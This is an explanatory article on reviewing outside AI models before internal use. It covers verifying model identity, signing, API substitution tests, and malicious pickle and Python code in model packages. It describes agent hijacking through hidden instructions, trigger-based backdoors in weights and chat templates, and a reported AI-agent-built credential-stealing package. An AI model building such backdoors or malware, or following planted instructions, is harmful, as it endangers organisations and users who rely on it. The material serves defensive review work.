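# Red teaming imported and third-party AI models before internal use

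## What an outside model brings with it and what the review looks for

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find its failures before use. Companies that train large AI models do this to their own models before release. Organisations that run a model someone else trained do similar work with much less information, because they did not choose the training data and mostly cannot question the people who did. Such a model is an outside model, whether it was downloaded, is reached through a vendor's programming interface (API) or came inside a bought product. Many outside models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. The intake review is the set of checks and attacks that an outside model goes through before employees get it. Much of the review is red teaming, and the rest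 is closer to malware checking and ordinary quality measurement.

Such models are already widely used, and much of that use leaves little trace. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China examined three American companies for *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 20 November 2026 report that warns against dependence on Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, the open-weight model family from China's Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had each cost at least $5,000 to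 run.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so a security team that looked for outside models in purchasing records would have missed all of these models. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The possible delay is a fair argument for reviewing models before adopting them.

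For example, suppose a software company wants to give its developers a coding assistant without sending its source code to an outside vendor. An engineer finds a promising open-weight coding model on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, and proposes running it on the company's own machines.

### The parts of a model package

What the engineer downloads is a folder, and the files in it do quite different jobs. Together they make up the model package. Wu (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, lists the usual contents, to which many packages add a chat template:

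- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. They take up nearly all of the download, usually across several numbered files with an index.
- The configuration is a short text file that gives the name of the model's architecture and its dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A second small file usually holds default settings for generating text.
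- The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces, or tokens, that the model takes as input, and turns the model's output back into text.
- The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single run of text the model reads, with markers for who wrote what. It need not be very small: one package on Hugging Face has a template of 233 lines.
- Some packages include Python code, which the serving software needs when it does not already know the architecture.
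- The README, or model card, is the publisher's own description of the model.

The order in which software opens these files matters for the review. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes that order for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. vLLM first reads the configuration and looks up the model type it finds there. If neither vLLM nor Hugging Face's own software library recognises the type, the configuration can point to a Python file in the package, which vLLM runs only if the operator has switched on a setting that trusts code from the package. vLLM also needs the tokenizer and the weights. It loads the weights from safetensors files, a format that holds numbers and cannot run code, or from an older PyTorch format if the package has no safetensors files.

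Wu also points out that for a well-known architecture, the package does not contain the model's definition. The configuration gives a name and some sizes, and the installed software supplies the computation. The files are therefore only part of what will run, so a reviewer should also record the version of the serving software.

### Three ways of using an outside model

The company in the example would hold the weights itself. It could instead use the same model through a vendor's API or buy a coding product that includes it. How much a reviewer can examine depends on which option the company chooses.

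A company that has the weights on its own machines can inspect every file, keep one version indefinitely and repeat a test on the same model a year later. It also takes on all the risk of loading the files.

A company that uses a model through an API receives no model files, so a malicious package is the vendor's problem first. The reviewer can only send inputs and study outputs, the vendor may change the model without changing its name, and every prompt goes outside the company. The cyber agencies of eight countries cover this case in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from March 2026 from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They suggest writing terms into the contract early, including audit rights and limits on training with the customer's data.

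Reviewers have the least to work with when the model comes inside a purchased product, because the buyer may not know which model it is. Anysphere built the flagship model of its Cursor coding product on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and IANS reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Test results from one of these arrangements can't be assumed to hold for another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that tests through Z.ai's API or another host's might come out differently, especially tests of security and refusals. A company that plans to host the weights should red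 team its hosted copy with the settings it plans to use.

### Three kinds of trouble

A model package may contain code that attacks the machine that loads it. Some file formats for saved models can carry instructions as well as numbers. An attacker can put malicious code in the weights file, an installation script or a helper program, and it runs when someone loads the model. The model may still work well afterwards, because the attack doesn't depend on its answers. NCSC New Zealand cites research from 2025 which found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites without the sites' security checks flagging them. Its guidance also describes how an attacker can hide pieces of malware among the weights for other code to reassemble later.

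A second possibility is that someone has planted a backdoor in the model, a behaviour that appears only when a particular word, phrase or condition, called the trigger, is present. The files contain only numbers and load harmlessly. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary use and tests show nothing odd. The coding company would worry about a model that writes sound code until some detail of the company's own projects appears in the prompt. Checking that the download matches the publisher's copy does not help if the alteration happened before publication. There is less evidence of backdoors affecting real organisations than there is for malicious files. The joint guidance gives case studies of malicious model files and of poisoned training data, but none of a backdoored model in use.

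An outside model is probably much more likely to be easy to manipulate or to write poor code than to have been tampered with. Manipulation matters most when the model works as an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as a shell, a code repository or email. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a bug report, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. This is agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection. No current model appears to be immune. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Those were leading models from reputable developers, so a reputable origin does not show that a model can resist hijacking.

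### Which step of the review finds what

These problems need different tests, in the order below. The reviewer has to establish the exact version of the model first, because each result applies only to that version. The file check has to come before any test that runs the model, because hostile code in a package runs when the package is loaded.

| Step | Trouble it addresses | Main method |
|---|---|---|
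| Establish which model it is | A swapped, renamed or undisclosed model; every later step depends on this one | Records and comparison |
| Check the files | A package that attacks the machine | Scanning |
| Search for hidden triggers | A model altered to misbehave on cue | Analysis of the weights and of behaviour |
| Attack the model as an agent | An unaltered model that is easy to hijack | Red teaming |
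| Test refusals | An unaltered model that helps with harmful requests | Benchmarks and red teaming |
| Measure code and answers | An unaltered model that does poor work | Benchmarks |

The results then set the conditions for hosting the model, approving it and testing it again.

Scanning, benchmarking and red teaming are easy to confuse, partly because vendors sell tools for all three under similar names. A scanner checks files for known signs of malicious content without needing to run the model. A benchmark runs the model on a fixed set of tasks and scores the results, which shows how well it does when nobody is trying to make it fail. In red teaming, a person or program looks for inputs that make the model fail and adjusts them based on what the model does. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes benchmarking and red teaming as complementary, with red teaming aimed at failures that ordinary quality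 testing may not expose.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested both its coding ability and its resistance to hijacking. The model scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of 489 real software problems from GitHub. CAISI then ran it as an agent in a simulated office and planted hostile instructions in the emails, calendar and documents. Using a separate set of trials, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 published attacks for each situation. The chosen attacks never hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to write new attacks tailored to GLM-5.2. The model withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the closed American ones. A reviewer who used only the published attacks would have recorded a perfect score and missed that difference.

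### Why internal use changes the priorities

Most published safety testing assumes a public product with anonymous users, some of whom want instructions for something dangerous. An internal coding assistant has a different set of likely attackers. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) sort attackers by what they can access. One type, the stranger who types hostile prompts, is mostly absent inside a company, where each user has a login and a manager. Three other types remain: outsiders who control content that the model will later read (web pages, PDFs, tickets, code repositories), attackers who tamper with the package on its way to the company, and insiders with privileged access to logs and settings.

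The model's inputs also change, as developers paste in proprietary source code, internal design documents and, sooner or later, a password or an access key. The model is a file of numbers that produces text, so it cannot send any of this anywhere by itself. The material can leak only through the surrounding software, such as a tool that can reach the internet or a log that too many people can read, or through generated code that a developer runs without much thought. Secure hosting closes some of these routes.

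So a review for internal use gives hijacking and the quality of the code most of the priority that a public chatbot's developer gives to refusals. How strongly it prioritizes them depends on what happens to the model's output, and internal uses sort well into three levels on that basis.

Chat without tools carries the lowest risk because a developer reads the model's answer and decides whether to act on it. The main risk is that someone believes bad advice.

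At the level of code suggestions, the model reads files from the developer's editor and proposes code, which the developer accepts or rejects. Its output now ends up in the company's products. A developer who accepts dozens of suggestions a day will not read each one closely, so a planted or accidental tendency to write insecure code can affect many parts of those products before anyone notices.

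An agent with credentials may run commands, change a repository, read tickets or query a database before anyone has read its output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A successful jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, can make a connected agent carry out a command, whereas a chatbot without tools would only produce forbidden text.

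The level depends on these powers, not the product's name. A "chat" window that can search the company wiki and send messages with the user's login counts as an agent. Identity and file checks are the same at all three levels because a hostile package does its damage when it is loaded, whatever the model is for. Hijacking tests can be light for plain chat but need to be thorough for an agent.

### Attack success rate, and what zero failures means

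Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. If 12 of 200 planted instructions get an agent to leak a test password, the rate is 6%.

For any model, the measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the test conditions. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff attacked agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, tried them on user tasks they had held back, and reached 81%. In another test with five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% when the attacker had 25 tries.

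If every goal had succeeded 57% of the time independently on each try, 25 tries would have raised the success rate to almost 100%. It reached only 80%, so some goals must have been much harder than the average implied. The goals also differed in how much damage they would do, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately. A reviewer at the coding company should care far more about a 5% success rate for running a malicious script than a 60% rate for sending a pointless email.

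Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each measured attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the attacker's goals and resources, the settings of the system under attack, the definition of success and how repeated tries are counted. Two rates can be compared only if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate estimates its own probability well. The method for judging success is often weak, because it commonly relies on another model or a keyword search. The practical advice for an intake review is to also test a model the company already trusts, using the same procedure, effort and judge. The individual attacks may differ, because a real attacker would tailor them to each model.

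A reference model can also help the reviewer judge whether an attack's success is evidence that the imported model is unsafe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows that an attack method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate.

Often the result is zero, and then the number of trials is what counts. Suppose that attacks really succeed with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve:

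(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Zero successes in 30 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the success rate, and zero in 300 gives about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes. Even a 1% rate matters for an agent that regularly reads hostile text, because an attacker who makes 25 independent tries at that rate has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

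Kaur works out how much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. If a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, the odds that its true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only about 1.3. A few hundred trials can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

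The rule also needs independent trials, and a large number of attempts does not guarantee them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares counts that AI developers have published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, and neither can be used directly as *n*. The paper adds that a reported 0% without a denominator does not establish that the count was exactly zero. In the coding company's case, 300 runs of one planted instruction in one repository would support a 1% bound only for that instruction in that repository. A bound for hijacking in general would need 300 scenarios that differ in the goal, wording and location of the hostile text, drawn from material like what the agent will encounter.

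The bound also covers only inputs of the kind in the test. If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that appears in none of the 300 scenarios, the model can pass all 300 and still fail every time an input contains the phrase.

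## Establishing which model it is

Those rates and bounds apply only to the weights the coding company tested, not to different weights it later serves under the same name. The reviewer can identify the exact files of a downloaded model with near certainty, but the evidence for which model is behind an API is statistical, and some of it is weak.

### Checking a download

Hugging Face usually hosts many copies of a popular model. Besides the developer's own upload, there may be re-uploads, fine-tunes and quantised copies, which store the parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Their names can differ by a few characters. The engineer at the coding company should start from the developer's website and follow its link to the repository, because a search by name can turn up someone else's copy.

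The publisher can also change a repository after the review. Hugging Face gives every saved revision of a repository its own identifier, so the reviewer should record the identifier of the reviewed revision and have every server fetch that revision. The recorded revision should cover the whole model package, since a new chat template changes the model's input text even if the weights stay the same.

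The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different string, so a hash is far more sensitive to changes than any test of behaviour. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. Comparing the altered file's hash with the original's would have revealed the change.

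That comparison needs a trustworthy reference value. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file proves nothing about the file's behaviour, because an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the hash. A match shows only that two files are identical, so it can't rule out a backdoor planted before release.

A digital signature helps establish where the reference value came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software hashes every file in the package, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone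 has altered a listed file, the check fails.

The value of a valid signature depends on what ties the key to a publisher. The standard accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, but the recipient then has to find out some other way whose key it is. The standard also works with Sigstore, a free signing service. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore has the signer log in through an identity provider and records the identity and signature in a log that verifiers consult. The reviewer then has to tell the verification program which identity to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown account provides no assurance.

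Adoption of model signing seems limited so far. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also worked with Kaggle, Google's model site, on a prototype that signs models automatically as their authors upload them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that Hugging Face could build the signing library into its site in the same way. Still, a reviewer should be prepared for a Hugging Face download to be unsigned. Signing at upload would show which account uploaded the files, but OpenSSF notes that nothing on these sites indicates whether an upload matches what its developers meant to train.

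Quantising a model rewrites its weights files, so the publisher's signature on the original does not match the quantised copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". A company that needs a smaller copy can verify the original, quantise it on its own machines and sign the result with its own key, rather than rely on a stranger's conversion. The company can also sign any other model it approves, whether or not the publisher signed it, and have its servers check the company's signature each time they load the model.

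### Fine-tunes, merges and renamed models

Identifying a model exactly doesn't show where it came from. Few of the models on Hugging Face were trained from scratch. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on extra data, and a merge combines the parameters of several models, often by weighted average. Someone can also upload an existing model under a new name. Hashes don't help trace these relationships, since even one step of further training changes the hash.

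The documentation is also poor. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there had no documented parentage. Where the site does list parentage, its accuracy mostly depends on the uploader's honesty.

A reviewer who has the weights can compare them against likely parents. *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, or about 1 to 2% of the file at the usual 16 bits per parameter. It samples the same positions in every model, so it can compare any two directly. For a merge, it uses least squares to find the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the sampled numbers. Results like these are statistical. *AttnDiff* (2026), which describes a different fingerprinting method, warns that a wrong attribution could lead to legal accusations against an innocent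 developer and recommends human review.

A derived model can inherit its base model's training data, habits and weaknesses, including any backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee makes this argument about Chinese models that companies adapt, rename and pass on inside other products. But the inheritance is partial, and further training can change a model's output even on text unlike the new training data. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming data and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. A statistical test detected the change in its continuations even after a single pass through the programming data.

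A known weakness in the base model is a good reason to look for the same weakness in the derived model, which still needs its own testing even if tests of the base model found no problems.

### The Composer 2 case

Customers of Anysphere's Cursor had neither weights nor documentation to help them identify the base of its new Composer 2 model. In March 2026, users noticed references to Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family, and pressed the company to explain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training.

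The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and describes that further training. Cursor first continued the model's basic training on a large body of data, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the model works as an agent.

The share of computation doesn't measure how much of Kimi's behaviour survived. The further training, at three quarters of the total, may have replaced many of the base model's behaviours and left others unchanged. Only tests of Composer 2 could settle that. A customer who had barred Moonshot's models, or who knew of a flaw in Kimi K2.5, needed the base model's name to act on either. Customers got the name because somebody noticed a stray reference, which a more careful vendor might not have left.

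The model's name also mattered outside security teams. In April the chairmen of the two House committees wrote to Anysphere about the model. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes Moonshot as one of the companies publicly implicated in collecting American models' outputs on a large scale to train their own.

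### The AI bill of materials

The chairmen's November report proposed an "AI bill of materials", which IANS describes as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The idea comes from software, where a bill of materials lists a program's components. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by ralphbean on a software development site, suggests that the list for a model would cover its components, training datasets, underlying foundation models and software dependencies. A separate record, called a provenance attestation, would describe how the developer built the model. CycloneDX, a standard for software bills of materials, can already list models and datasets.

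With such a list, Composer 2's customers would have known from the start that it was built on Kimi K2.5. But the supplier writes the list, and a signature only shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, not whether it is complete or true. A buyer who holds the weights can check the base model entry with the lineage methods above, but has no comparable way to check the training data entry. A buyer without the weights has little way to check either. The list is still worth asking for, because a supplier who has made a specific written statement is easier to hold to account than one who has said nothing.

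### Testing the identity of a model behind an API

An API customer should ask for a dated version of the model instead of a general name that the vendor can reassign to a different model. The vendor could still supply something else, and some sellers do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Each endpoint was sold as a particular well-known model, and eleven failed an identity test. Two sold as GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These resellers do not disclose where their access comes from, so the failure rate should not be applied to established vendors, but it is a good reason to keep developers from buying cheap access on their own.

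Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models gave at most a family name and developer. The models gave reliable answers about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually worked. Benchmark scores are not much better at distinguishing closely related models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

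Fingerprinting is better at catching an outright swap. LLMmap, the tool behind the reseller results, sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints they had set up, sending 100 queries to each. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. A dishonest provider could still recognise the questions and route them to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

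Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced, needs no list of suspects. The reviewer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. The distance between the sets is

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the API, E means the average, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both sources are the same model, answers agree as often across the two sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be chance, the reviewer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often shuffling gives a distance as large.

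Gao and colleagues tested for changes such as quantisation using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical change in about three trials out of four. It caught swaps between unrelated models essentially every time, and swaps between close Llama relatives about 75% of the time.

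"Model Equality Testing" audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The providers were not necessarily dishonest, since they may have quantised the model or implemented a setting incorrectly.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can make detection much harder by sending only some of the traffic to a substitute model. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from a quantised copy, model equality testing did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for this problem. It uses one API answer per prompt and prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't single out the audit.

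Honest providers complicate matters further, because they choose different settings for how the model picks its words. A test strict enough to catch a little substitution may flag all of them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates such settings. The reviewer runs the claimed model locally and scores each API answer by how surprising it is to that model:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

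The sums run over the tokens of the answer. For each token, *s* measures how unlikely it was under the local model, and *H* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of *s* if the local model had generated the token itself. The reviewer then adjusts a single temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This corrects for most honest differences, because they shift all the answers together. Answers from a substitute still stand out, and the test flags the endpoint if too many have a *z* above 3. The limit in the main experiments was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

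When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Its false alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary endpoints. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution in the short-answer experiments. But API-TAIL almost never detected the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with long answers, even when a quarter of the requests went to it. An unannounced switch between neighbouring versions is also the substitution that a customer of a reputable vendor is most likely to encounter.

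API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. IRIS, a test developed by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, needs only an endpoint that the reviewer trusts. It uses requests for random digits or strings, because each model has its own biases when generating them. Among pairs of models that differ enough for the method to work, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 when 30% of requests went to a substitute. The number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the diverted share, so detecting 3% would take about ten times as many as detecting 30%.

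IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were supposedly serving the same model, which the paper attributes to real differences in quantisation and low-level software. If almost every pair of hosts differs, a failed comparison with another host is weak evidence of cheating. The coding company would learn more by sampling its own endpoint on the day of the review and using model equality testing to compare later samples with that baseline. This also works for closed models, but it can't show that the endpoint was serving the right model when the baseline was taken.

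Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token, which is much more sensitive to a change in weights than the text is. However, Cai and colleagues found small differences in these probabilities even between machines running the same model. A provider can also run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can attest to the code and weights it has loaded. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider, and needs a published hash to compare the weights with.

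### What the review loses without the weights

Even the statistical tests may not work on a model inside a finished product, because the product adds its own instructions to every prompt and these change the answers. One API provider in the API-TAIL study openly added such instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A buyer of such a product depends mainly on the contract and the bill of materials.

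The form in which the company gets the model also limits the later steps of the review:

| Later step | Weights in hand | Through an API | Inside a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the files | Possible | Impossible; the vendor has them | Impossible unless the product installs the model locally |
| Search for hidden triggers | In the weights and in behaviour | In behaviour only | In behaviour only, through the product's own prompts |
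| Attack the model as an agent | Possible, on a fixed copy | Possible, on the version served that day | Possible, but only together with the product's defences |
| Test refusals, code and answers | Possible, on a fixed copy | Possible, on the version served that day | Possible for the product as a whole |
| Repeat a test on the same model | At any time | Only while the vendor keeps that version | Rarely |

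If the provider says the API serves an open-weight model, the reviewer can recover some of this by downloading that model, examining its weights and testing statistically whether the API serves the same model. The test is least reliable for backdoors, because a backdoored copy like Tanveer's altered Phi-2 would give almost the same answers as the original to ordinary prompts, and a test built from such prompts would very probably pass it.

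## Checking the files for code that runs

The coding company now knows exactly which files it has downloaded, but nobody has loaded them. The reviewer first needs to find out what each file can do. Weights files in older formats and Python files in the package can contain code that attacks the machine directly. The chat template usually can't do this, but it can change the text the model receives with every request.

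### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, including trained models. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* how this lets a file run code. When a program saves an object, the object can name a function and some arguments for rebuilding it, and pickle writes both into the file. When the file is loaded, the interpreter imports that function and calls it with those arguments. A legitimate model might name a function that reads weights from disk. An attacker can name one that runs a shell command, and Python calls it with all the permissions of whoever is loading the model.

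Warnings about this go back to at least 2011, but pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model in no other format. The developers of well-known language models now mostly publish in safer formats, but people who fine-tune those models sometimes add a pickle copy when they share them. The coding company is therefore more likely to find pickle files in a stranger's fine-tuned model than in an original release.

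Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file holds only the values of the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so the loader has no functions to call. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file unless the described weights fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't attach a program to the end.

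GGUF, the usual format for quantised models, doesn't prevent an attacker from storing a whole program after the weights. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of the file listed in its header and ignores anything after the weights. Loading the model doesn't run the stored program, so the attacker needs another way to start it.

Safetensors only makes the weights file safe to load. The weights may still contain a backdoor, and the package may include Python code, a malicious chat template or a leftover pickle copy of the weights. Avoiding pickle does not always prevent a model file from running code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in the Python libraries Keras and Skops that let a model file open a command shell during loading.

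### Python code in the package

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found Python code for loading the model in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Hugging Face's library runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code can then do anything on the machine that the user can. Siddiq and colleagues read developers' discussions of the setting and found that many developers thought it only allowed the library to load metadata.

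A clean scan result on Hugging Face is no evidence that this code is safe. Siddiq and colleagues ran four malware and model scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs at loading. The model scanners mainly inspect saved model files. General-purpose code analysers read the Python files, but most of their findings have little to do with malice. Bandit, for example, reported problems in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there concerned a kind of check that Python programmers use routinely.

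Attackers have already used this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog uncovered in November 2026. A new account published a fake Llama fine-tune whose configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. With the setting on, these files ran before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the package and tested it on its own machine, so the package first stole the agent's credentials. Five hours later, the same account posted a second model under a new name. This model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

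### What file scanners catch and miss

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes scanners as the most widely used protection against malicious pickle files. Siddiq and colleagues studied five model-sharing sites and found that only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning of uploads.

Most scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and look for functions on a blocklist. A blocklist is never complete, because Python and its common libraries offer many ways to start a program or open a network connection. It also produces false alarms, because many of these functions have harmless uses.

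A restricted loader has a list of allowed functions and refuses any file that calls something else. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has included one since 2022 and used it by default since late 2024. Restricted loaders are much harder to get past, but they also refuse harmless models that use unlisted functions. *PickleBall* describes a loader of the same name that tries to reduce this problem by working out a separate list for each model library.

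Kellas and colleagues compared several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tried more tools on the same models. Their own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and watches for harmful behaviour. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. A dash in the table means neither paper gives a result.

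| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models rejected, of 252 | New malicious uploads caught, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other patterns | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | Analysis of the pickle instructions | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelTracer | Watching the model load | 44 | 0 | – |
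| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowed list | 84 | 95 | – |
| PickleBall | Allowed list for each library | 84 | 51 | – |
| ModelShield | Watching the model load and run | 47 | 0 | 41 |

The last column covers only models that ModelShield found, so it can't show the ones ModelShield missed. Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight. Fickling did badly on the older models because it couldn't read many of the files.

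ModelScan caught 89% of the older malicious models but only 29% of the new ones. The older set was an easy test, since it consisted almost entirely of models that scanners had already caught. Many of the new uploads used functions missing from the scanners' blocklists, or compressed formats that ModelScan and PickleScan could not open. One contained code to give its author remote control of any machine that loaded it. It was on Hugging Face for three days without a warning from the site's scanners, and was downloaded 108 times. The repository described a model of about 300 megabytes, but the weights file was only about 10 kilobytes, so checking the file size would have exposed it.

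Malicious uploads are rare, at about one in 2,600 in this sample, and Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Most alarms are therefore false. The scanners flagged 565 models in the check on 10,000, and all but eight of those were harmless. A site with millions of models can't investigate alarms at that rate, but a company that reviews a few models a year can and should look at the instruction behind each alarm before dismissing it.

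### Backdoors in the chat template

The chat template builds the text that the model reads. It is usually written in the templating language Jinja2, and the serving software runs it at every request. Jinja2 supports conditions, so if the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template can insert an extra instruction that the chat window doesn't show. The template can place this instruction in the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions, so the model gives it high priority.

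Serving software can restrict what a template does on the machine. This is worth doing, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the harmful part is ordinary text that the model reads.

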